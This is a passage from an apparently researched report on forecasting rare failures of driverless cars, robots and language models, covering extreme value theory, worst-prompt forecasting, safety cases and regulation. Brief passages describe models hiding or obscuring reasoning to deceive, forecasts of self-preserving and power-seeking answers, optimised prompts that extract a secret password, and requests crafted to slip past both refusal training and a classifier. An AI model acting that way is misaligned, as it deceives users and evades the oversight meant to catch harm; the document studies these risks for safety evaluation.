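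Replaying real conversations is therefore a good way to reduce the problem for everyday misbehaviour. But a model could still behave well until it detects a rare opportunity to misbehave, and a sample of ordinary conversations may contain no such opportunity. Recognition rates could also be similar on average but differ in the few cases that matter most. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a set of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive after release, then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action over that set. Their experiments with single tokens are still far from this.

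### When the judge is wrong

Deployment Simulation uses the same judging model before and after release. That makes the comparison fair, but an accurate forecast does not show that the judge is right. If the judge misses half of all unsafe replies about self-harm, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate, and they can still agree. False alarms are again a danger because the cases are rare. Wrongly flagging one in 27,000 harmless replies would be enough to produce the whole self-harm rate of 3.7 per 100,000.

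A judge may also be biased towards certain models. Sheahan and Carroll had an OpenAI model assess replies from 15 models made by four companies, and acknowledged that it might rate other OpenAI models too highly. When they repeated the test with o3, an older OpenAI model, as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. The ranking therefore did not depend on one particular judge, but both judges were OpenAI models and could share a bias.

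Their ranking also matched Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs. That is surprising, because Petri tests for serious misconduct and WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults may be a good guide to dangerous ones, or that Petri's overall score may itself depend mainly on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes.

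Some misbehaviour is visible only in a model's written reasoning. For example, a judge can detect concealed uncertainty by comparing a confident answer with doubts that the model wrote down beforehand. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for such behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may write down less of their reasoning or learn to obscure it. The measured rate of deception could then fall even if the models deceived people just as often.

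## Forecasting unseen failures from near misses and high-risk prompts

Even a perfectly accurate judge finds nothing if none of the replies it reads contains the failure. But some of those replies may have come close, and extreme value theory can be used to predict unseen failures from the closest cases. This branch of statistics describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample grows. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river records. Safety researchers replace the river level with a score for how close each drive or conversation came to a failure.

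### Why the largest values follow a pattern

Suppose that a score exceeds any level *x* with probability e^(−*x*). In *n* independent measurements, the chance that none exceeds *x* is (1 − e^(−*x*))ⁿ. Writing *x* as ln *n* + *z* turns this into (1 − e^(−*z*)/*n*)ⁿ, which for large *n* is very close to

e^(−e^(−*z*))

This formula, the Gumbel distribution, no longer contains *n*. A larger sample moves the largest value upwards but leaves the shape of its distribution unchanged. The largest of 1,000 measurements is typically near ln 1,000, or 6.9, and the largest of a million is near 13.8. Every tenfold increase in sample size adds 2.3, so someone with 1,000 measurements can roughly predict the largest of a million.

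Real scores seldom follow such a simple rule, but the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem applies to a wide range of them. If the largest value, once shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers scores whose tails thin out roughly exponentially. The Fréchet family covers scores with heavier tails, where each tenfold increase in the sample multiplies the largest value instead of adding to it. The Weibull family covers scores with an upper limit, which the largest value approaches.

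Using only the single largest value wastes data, so engineers often choose a high threshold and fit a curve to every value beyond it. If the threshold is high enough, the amount *y* by which a value exceeds it approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > *y*) = (1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* sets how quickly the tail thins out, and the shape *ξ* sets its type. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*). A positive *ξ* gives a heavier tail, and a negative *ξ* gives a tail that ends at a finite value. Once engineers estimate both numbers from the data, they can calculate the probability of an excess larger than any they have observed.

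### From near misses to crashes

The usual score for driving is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 12 metres from a stopped van and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds. Engineers negate this value so that larger values are more dangerous and a crash corresponds to zero. They then fit the tail of the distribution to near misses and extend it to zero to estimate the probability of a crash.

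Suppose cameras at a junction record 200 near misses a week with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and the fitted scale parameter is 0.2 seconds. The predicted number of crashes then depends heavily on the shape parameter.

| Shape *ξ* | Chance that a near miss is a crash | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 in 1,800 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 270 | 39 |

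A year of recordings could reliably distinguish these three shapes, but a week of recordings could not, even though one shape predicts a crash once a century and another predicts one every nine or ten days.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compared such predictions with police records from five junctions in Leeds, England. The researchers simulated the near misses because planners may want to know how dangerous a junction will be before it is built. A neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled the simulated vehicles. When the researchers fitted each of five simulated hours separately and averaged the results, the prediction for every junction fell within the 95 percent interval around its actual crash rate. When they combined the five hours before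 fitting, the predictions for three of the five junctions fell within that interval.

This is a weak test, because the five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years. At the junction with one crash, any prediction between 0.01 and 1.86 crashes a year would have counted as correct. The two procedures also gave very different predictions from the same simulated near misses. At one junction, one procedure predicted 1.79 crashes a year and the other predicted 0.01. At another junction, the combined fit gave a tail that stopped at a time to collision of about 0.2 seconds, so it predicted that crashes could not happen there, although police had recorded two. The researchers simulated the morning rush hour and scaled the result up to every hour of the year, which should make the predictions too high.

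Counting the simulator's crashes gave far less accurate estimates. At the junction with the most crashes, the simulated drivers crashed 27 times in five hours, equivalent to 47,304 crashes a year, while the real figure was 2.67 a year. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes. Extrapolating from near misses avoided relying on the least realistic part of the simulation.

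Automated vehicles can also record near misses. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes work by Anis and colleagues, who fitted extreme-value models to sensor data from automated vehicles on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) presents a model for whole road corridors. Both approaches estimate the crash risk of a road at a given time, not the failure rate of the software driving the car.

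Hard braking is easier to record than time to collision, since a phone connected to the car is enough. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Eighteen times as many road segments had hard-braking data as crash data. Segments with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes, after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and lanes. At one California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state.

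Hard braking correlates with crashes, but there is no fixed number of crashes per thousand hard stops. The coefficient relating the two was more than ten times larger in Virginia than in California. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a road segment with twice as much hard braking would have about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia but 1.4 percent more in California. A company could use braking data to find dangerous places, but would need local crash data to predict how many crashes will happen there.

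### Crashes that are not worse near misses

All these methods treat a crash as a more extreme near miss. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicit by placing ordinary encounters, near misses and collisions on one spectrum of increasing danger. But *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that measures such as time to collision can rank dangers but cannot reliably give the absolute risk of a crash, noting that countless encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. It also argues that extreme value theory does not solve the problem, because the theory needs strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to check.

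The objection is strongest when crashes and near misses have different causes. Li and colleagues cite an earlier rule that near misses can stand in for crashes only if the two have similar causal mechanisms and are strongly correlated. A driver who brakes hard has noticed the danger, but many crashes happen because the driver didn't notice it. Similarly, an automated car that cannot correctly identify a pedestrian, like Uber's in Tempe, may brake too late. An automated car that kept generous distances could have very few near misses and still crash regularly into objects it had failed to detect.

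The forecast also depends on the choice of score. A Waymo car driving between cones into an empty closed lane has a long time to collision until a worker appears in front of it. Engineers could score its distance from the cones instead, but only if they had already thought of that kind of failure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found that none could fully replace it.

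### Forecasting the worst prompt

Testers can measure near misses more directly in language models. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once in 3,000 tries, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly see a refusal, but the prompt is closer to a failure than one that gets a harmful answer once in a billion tries. Jones and colleagues use these elicitation probabilities to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to get a harmful answer.

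They begin by estimating the elicitation probability *p* of each test query and converting it into a score:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Probabilities cannot exceed one, so a straight line through them would eventually give impossible values. The two logarithms remove that limit. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 100 becomes −1.53, and one half becomes 0.37.

The researchers then take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 scores at least as high as the highest, two in 1,000 at least as high as the second, and so on. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

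ln(share of queries) = *a* × score + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* by least squares. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they set the share to 1/*n*, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is about 1 in 3,000 and the tenth-highest is six in a million. For simplicity, the line in this example passes through those two points instead of being fitted to all ten.

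| Rarity of the query | −ln *p* | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 12 | −2.48 | 0.0006% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 8 | −2.08 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.33 | −1.67 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.56 | −1.27 | 2.9% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −ln *p* by two-thirds. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore get a harmful answer about 3 percent of the time, roughly 85 times as often as the worst query in the test.

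Hundreds of other queries also carry some risk. If users sent each of the 100,000 queries once and their probabilities all fell on the line, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be a little over 20 percent. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and it can be high even when no single query often produces a harmful answer.

They expect a Gumbel tail partly because of an analogy with training. A language model's average error falls along a similar line as developers train it with more computing power, and searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy makes the line plausible, but the evidence for it is how well the forecasts matched.

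### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used a small set of queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in a larger set, then measured that risk. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, compared with 72 percent across all set sizes and models.

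For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln *p* follows a log-normal distribution. This underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line through the ten highest scores. A bell curve depends mainly on typical queries, which may be a poor guide to the worst ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

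The difference was larger in forecasts of the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level, such as 50 percent. The straight-line forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The researchers made these forecasts only when a test would be expected to contain fewer than one such query, which for a test of 1,000 queries means a true share below 1 in 1,000.

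Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one exact sentence containing a key fact, because software can calculate this without generating thousands of answers. But a real user could learn the same fact from many different sentences. In a smaller experiment that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the cases in which the worst query would succeed more than half the time, even though no tested query had.

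The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. But answers to such questions may not reliably predict what an agent does with real tools.

These tests extended forecasts by a factor of at most about 1,000. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would require a factor of a million, and nobody can check that forecast before release. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same population, so it does not cover attackers who learn from each refusal. Jones and colleagues compare the method to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from temperatures measured near the surface. Such a prediction could be wrong in the many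 lakes that have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, and the method could fail in a similar way.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) derived the sources of the forecast's errors. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast is too high on average, because the fitting method treats the ten highest scores as exact when they vary by chance. This makes the fitted line too flat, so extending it to rarer events gives scores that are too high.

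The bias grows with the length of the forecast. With ten scores and a hundredfold extension, it averages 1.53 times the rise in the score when the sample grows 2.7-fold. In the worked example, correcting for it would reduce the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries from about 3 percent to 1 percent. Jones and colleagues likewise found that their method overestimated more often than it underestimated. Overestimating is the safer error, although it could lead a company to hold back a model that is safe enough.

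A curved tail can also make the forecast too high or too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on several scores of WildChat conversations, including text length and toxicity, extrapolating from samples of 5,000 to 50,000. The forecast was much too high for some scores, apparently because the straight line went past their upper limit, and too low for another. A developer therefore cannot assume that a line that works for one kind of harm will work for another.

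A rare group of prompts with much higher scores than the rest can make the forecast far too low, even if the line fits the test data perfectly. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing no such queries, while 100,000 real queries would contain about ten. If the test misses them, the line describes only ordinary queries. Good-Turing estimates can indicate that unseen kinds of query probably exist, but they don't predict the scores of those queries.

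### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test and a larger simulated deployment, use the test scores to forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error, which they call the forecastability loss. Minimizing this loss alone often made models more predictable by making them worse, so the researchers blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task.

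In the first experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had to keep a one-word password secret. Most prompts were moderately strong attempts to extract it, and about one in 300 ended in text that software had optimised to make the model reveal it. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to keep the password secret made it about equally safe, but reduced the forecast error by a factor of less than 20 and changed the model's ordinary behaviour over 100 times as much.

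In the other experiment, a policy moved across an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal. Most layouts had no traps, but one in 650 was full of them. Forecastability training improved the forecast 14-fold, about as much as direct training did. With a simple correction fitted to the training tasks, the improvement was 52-fold for forecastability training and 26-fold for direct training.

The method helped much less when the researchers repeated the password game with an 8-billion-parameter model. It reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.4, mainly because the larger model's failures were already easier to forecast. That experiment had three runs, so it is weak evidence of how the method would work on the much larger models that companies sell.

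A more basic limitation is that the training sets contained examples of the rare group. The held-out passwords were new, but the optimised prompts came from the same generator as those in training. A developer who already has such prompts can train against them, as companies do after red-teaming. The experiments do not show that forecastability training makes a model predictable when someone invents a different kind of attack.

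### Applying the method to robots

Schwarzer and Niekum believe they are the first to use this forecasting method outside language models, and their grid experiment is the closest the method has come to a robot. The simulated policy moves one square at a time, and software can calculate exactly how far it falls short of the best route. Measuring a kitchen robot's risk in each situation would take repeated physical trials, and noise in the measurements would make the line harder to fit.

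A developer could still try something similar by recording how close a moving gripper comes to a dummy hand, or how hard it presses when it touches something. The closest approaches and hardest presses from several thousand runs might predict the worst contact in a million runs. This would suit a robot that sometimes misjudges distances by a few centimetres and very occasionally by more. It would not have predicted the Unitree H1's thrashing on a crane, because thousands of hours of steady standing would have contained no milder version of that failure.

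Forecasts for cars, robots and language models work only if the unseen failures belong to the same tail as the seen ones. A developer can partly check this by using 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 100,000, then testing all 100,000. A good match would show that the line holds over that range. But if one query in ten million belonged to a much more dangerous group, there would be a 99 percent chance that neither sample contained such a query, and the check would not detect the problem. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update the forecast after release. Queries from the dangerous group could then score far above the line, perhaps before any had produced a harmful answer.

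## Safety cases, standards and approval

A developer with test results, simulations and forecasts still has to decide whether its system is safe enough to release, and may have to persuade a regulator. It can explain its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways wrote safety cases long before driverless cars existed. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes a safety case for a driverless car as a formal explanation of how the company determines that the car is safe enough for public roads without a human driver.

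### A safety case for one hazard

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars stop for school buses. Its main claim might be that a car will pass a stopped bus with flashing red lights in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. The company cannot test this directly before release, so it argues from smaller claims. If the car recognises the bus and stays stopped, and nobody sends it forward, it will not pass the bus. The example is invented, but two of the doubts come from Waymo's experience in Austin.

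| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Recorded encounters in several cities, in rain, darkness and low sun | Buses elsewhere may have different lights or stop arms |
| The car stops, and stays stopped until the signals end | Simulated encounters, and staged ones on real streets | A later release may change how the car predicts what the bus will do |
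| A remote worker will not send the car past the bus | Tests in which workers answer queries about recorded buses | Workers may be more careful when they know it is a test |
| The company will notice if any of this is wrong | A search of the cars' logs for every stopped bus | If the car never recognised the bus, the search may miss it |

The chances of failure in the first three rows add up. If the company divides its allowance equally among them, the car must not fail to recognise a bus more than once in 30,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 90,000 independent recordings without a miss.

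After release, the company can test the main claim directly, which takes 30,000 encounters with stopped school buses without a car passing the bus. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus per school day, they would reach that number in ten school days. A test fleet of 50 cars would need 600 school days, or more than three school years.

This doesn't settle whether one in 10,000 is good enough. With 3,000 encounters a day, that rate would allow a car to pass a school bus about once every three school days. The safety case is also valid only for the software it describes. A sound case for Waymo's cars in July 2025 would have become invalid in August, when a new release led them to pass school buses.

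### Standards for driverless cars

ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Engineers change the car so that it handles the known unsafe situations safely, or keep it away from them. They look for unknown ones through road tests, simulation and analysis. Driving around a school bus to clear its path was an unknown unsafe situation until Waymo's engineers found it. Under the standard, the company developing the car sets its own criterion for how much risk may remain and has to justify it.

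UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It lists hazards and questions that the case must address, and requires an independent assessor to check the case. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the case stopped being true. An example would be the number of stopped buses a car passes per 10,000 encounters. UL 4600 sets no maximum failure rate, so two cars could conform to it and carry very different risks.

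Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company applies before a release. One compares the car with the attentive-driver model in simulated conflicts, and another compares its predicted crash rates with those of human drivers at each severity level. Others cover cybersecurity, cars that stop in bad places, and dangerous scenarios, including how fast engineers are still discovering new ones. The last requires Waymo to monitor the fleet continuously, with the option of suspending service.

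The criterion for traffic rules can use success rates per encounter, which is the right measurement for the school-bus case. But Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, because they think industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what rate of passing school buses Waymo would accept, or whether the August 2025 release stayed within that rate.

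The criteria do not combine into one number either. Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to total all the risks numerically, so people weigh the results together. Specialists report on each method, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with limits on the weather, the cities, the speed of the rollout or the total miles driven. A limit on miles is useful when the failure rate is uncertain, because halving the miles halves the expected number of failures whatever the rate is. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's crash data as the later check on whether its predictions were right.

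### Who approves a driverless car

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with the same technical basis. One, a UN Regulation, binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. The other is a template that the United States, China and others may turn into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

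Under both texts, a manufacturer must show in a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or a designated assessor reviews the case, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring the cars after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules depend more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks.

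A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than an average driver, but it is harder to measure because the crash rate of such drivers is not known. A manufacturer will probably have to compare its car with a model of such a driver, and the authority will have to judge both the model and the car.

The binding regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month. Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA, in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

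The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rule. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Before a car goes on sale, a national authority assesses its safety concept, audits the manufacturer, runs tests and checks whether the simulations are credible.

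Some of the tests have fixed limits. For example, if a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Waymo says its car in Santa Monica slowed by roughly 18 km/h before hitting the girl, so it would have been close to the limit. Anyone can check a result like that, but the tests cover only the situations on the list.

A footnote to the EU rule gives an indicative figure for the whole system of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. Showing by road driving alone that a car meets this figure would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU also limits most driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year, and a fleet of 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would need about five and a half years to accumulate those hours. The limit reduces the harm that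 an undetected fault could do, but it also slows the collection of evidence for lifting it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) takes the first step towards lifting the limit, for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h.

Driving software needs no federal approval in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet standards for parts such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA acts if it later finds a defect. A vehicle that departs from those standards needs an exemption. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted one to Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel. The exemption covers parts of eight standards and lets NHTSA widen the permitted operations as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, Mondaq reports. This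 process is close to approval in stages, but Zoox faces it because of its vehicle's unusual design, so a robotaxi built from an ordinary car can avoid it even if its software is worse.

Federal rules on how a car must drive are probably years away. NHTSA is helping to fund a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first performance standards. In June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). It is also preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, with comments open until July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). The latest federal proposal, from October, would let manufacturers fit cyan lamps that identify an automated car (Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026).

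States fill part of the gap. California's DMV approves where and under what conditions a driverless car may operate, and it can withdraw that permission, as it did for Waymo on freeways. China is regulating more directly, with a mandatory standard for automated driving that will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Standards for robots

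Several safety standards could apply to humanoid robots, but none fits well. A review by the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most assume a robot is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the British edition of the main standard for industrial robots, excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a humanoid dancing in a shopping mall.

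ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or help people walk. It dates from 2014, and a revision was moving into final approval in May 2026. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), the revision deals with identifying hazards and assessing risks but specifies no limits or test methods and has no means of enforcement. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a serious problem now that humanoids are heading for homes.

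A companion document describes tests, but ISO lets manufacturers choose which ones to run, and with what settings, based on their own risk assessments. A manufacturer will therefore not test for a hazard it hasn't foreseen, such as a child climbing over a cordon.

The contact-force limits are more concrete. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body, based largely on when contact begins to hurt. For a hand, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot traps it and 280 newtons for a brief blow. In the example about Figure AI, a blow from the robot's forearm is far over the limit without padding. Thick padding reduces the average force to 180 newtons, but if the padding acts like a spring, the peak force is twice the average, or 360 newtons, which is still over the limit.

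A force limit is valuable because it works even if nobody knows how often the robot will hit someone, but it suits a slow arm on a workbench better than a humanoid. The limits come from research on adults, and the robots in Xiangyang and Shaanxi hit small children in the face. Limiting the force of an arm also doesn't protect people from the weight of a robot that falls on them.

ISO 25785-1, the standard intended for self-balancing robots, was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to ISO, it covers machines with legs, wheels or other means of moving, but only in industrial settings. Robots in homes and malls will need a separate standard even after this one is finished.

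A standard could also limit severe injuries, for example to one per million hours. Machine safety already uses a similar limit for failures of safety functions such as emergency stops. At a level of reliability that robot makers often use, a safety function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate from the failure rates of the parts. The calculation leaves out injuries that happen while every part is working, such as when a robot kicks a child, so a stop circuit that meets its limit would not show that the robot meets the limit for injuries.

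Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a new conformity assessment for robots whose safety functions use AI, according to Humanoid Intel's *Humanoid robot safety*.

### Safety frameworks for language models

Neither the EU nor the United States requires a developer to get approval before releasing a language model. The main documents are safety frameworks that developers write themselves. These list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will add if a model acquires them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

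These thresholds are based on what a model can do, not how often it does it. This is an advantage for models below the threshold. A model that does not know how to make a poison cannot reveal the method, even in a billion conversations, so its developer does not need to estimate a failure rate. The developer must still show that the model lacks the knowledge and is not merely refusing to share it. Once a model has the knowledge, safety depends on safeguards that could fail in rare cases, and OpenAI's framework sets no maximum rate for such failures.

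A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. It typically gives the share of test prompts that the model answered acceptably. If the developer chose those prompts for their difficulty, the share is a poor guide to failure rates in real use. System cards would be much more useful for judging rare behaviour if they also forecast the number of failures per 100,000 ordinary replies and gave the lowest failure rate the method could detect.

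Developers can sign the European code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and explain why. They must then assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words instead of numbers.

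The developer sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office in a report that resembles a safety case. It must also monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. The code therefore covers rare behaviour, but a developer can comply without showing that any failure is rarer than a stated rate.

### Two safeguards that fail together

A model with dangerous knowledge usually has more than one safeguard. Its training teaches it to refuse, and a separate classifier checks its answers. Suppose each misses one harmful request in 1,000. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss the same request is

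1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of the requests that get past the training also get past the classifier, perhaps because neither recognises an unusual code. The chance becomes

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000.

About 100 in a million harmful requests would get through instead of one. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because each could still miss only one request in 1,000.

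The developer has to test the second safeguard on requests that got past the first. If it catches 30 out of 30, its miss rate on such requests could still be about 10 percent. To support the one-in-a-million figure, it would have to catch 3,000 in a row, and collecting that many from a random sample would take about 3 million harmful requests. Red-teamers could find 3,000 sooner, but those requests might not be typical. Attackers also look for requests that get past both safeguards.

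Safeguards of different kinds, such as a robot's software and a solid barrier, are less likely to share a weakness. The actions a safeguard can take also matter. A second check that can only stop a car makes the car less likely to pass a school bus, though it may cause needless stops. A remote worker can do more than stop the car, and can wrongly send it forward.

### How the three regimes differ

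| | Driverless car | Service robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | In the EU, a national authority; in the US, the company, plus state regulators in places such as California | Mostly the manufacturer, sometimes with a testing laboratory | The developer; in the EU, the AI Office can examine its reasoning |
| Numerical target | In the EU, an optional guide of one death per 10 million hours | Limits on contact force for some industrial robots, but no general limit on injury rates | Thresholds for capability or harm, but none for failure rates |
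| Before or after release | In the EU, approval before release; in the US, state permits before and federal action mainly after | Usually the manufacturer's own declaration before sale | No approval before release in the EU or US |
| What can force a withdrawal | A federal recall order, loss of a state permit or loss of EU approval | An order from a product-safety or workplace regulator, usually after an injury | In the EU, an order from the European Commission; otherwise mainly a court or the developer's own decision |

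Of the three systems, self-driving cars have the regulators with the strongest powers and the best failure data, partly because cars already had regulators, registration plates and crash reports when the software arrived. Cars are not necessarily the most dangerous of the three, since a severe failure of a language model could harm far more people than a car crash. Yet a developer can release a language model without anyone else's permission.

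### When the decision comes first

Critics argue that a safety case can rationalise a decision already made. By the time a company writes one, it may have spent billions on the product and announced a launch date. The company then looks for evidence that the product is safe, and readers may not notice what a long document full of true statements leaves out.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which missed the fire hazard it should have found. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had treated the work as a paperwork exercise because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

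One remedy is independent assessment by someone with no stake in the launch, who can ask for missing evidence. A European approval authority can also refuse to approve the car. In the process that Favarò and colleagues describe, everyone who approves a release works for Waymo, including those who test the safety case. But independence is not enough on its own. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser too. An assessor also needs enough time and access to find flaws, and the client must not be able to hire a more agreeable assessor instead.

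Another is to write down defeaters, which are specific findings that would show a claim to be false, and decide beforehand what will happen if one appears. In the school-bus case, the company could promise to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day if they passed three buses in the first 5,000 encounters. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more passes would be 1.4 percent, so the company would rarely have to restrict its cars unless its claim was wrong. Waymo refused a similar restriction in Austin.

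Defeaters are useful only if someone keeps looking for them, so supporters of safety cases also insist on monitoring after release. Data from a large fleet of self-driving cars could disprove a false claim about school buses within days. Disproving a false claim that the cars meet a target of one death per 10 million hours could take years. For a language model that helps someone make a weapon, the first evidence against the safety claim could be the catastrophe, so the developer would need to act on a less serious sign, such as a rise in the number of harmful requests that get past the model's training and are stopped only by the classifier.
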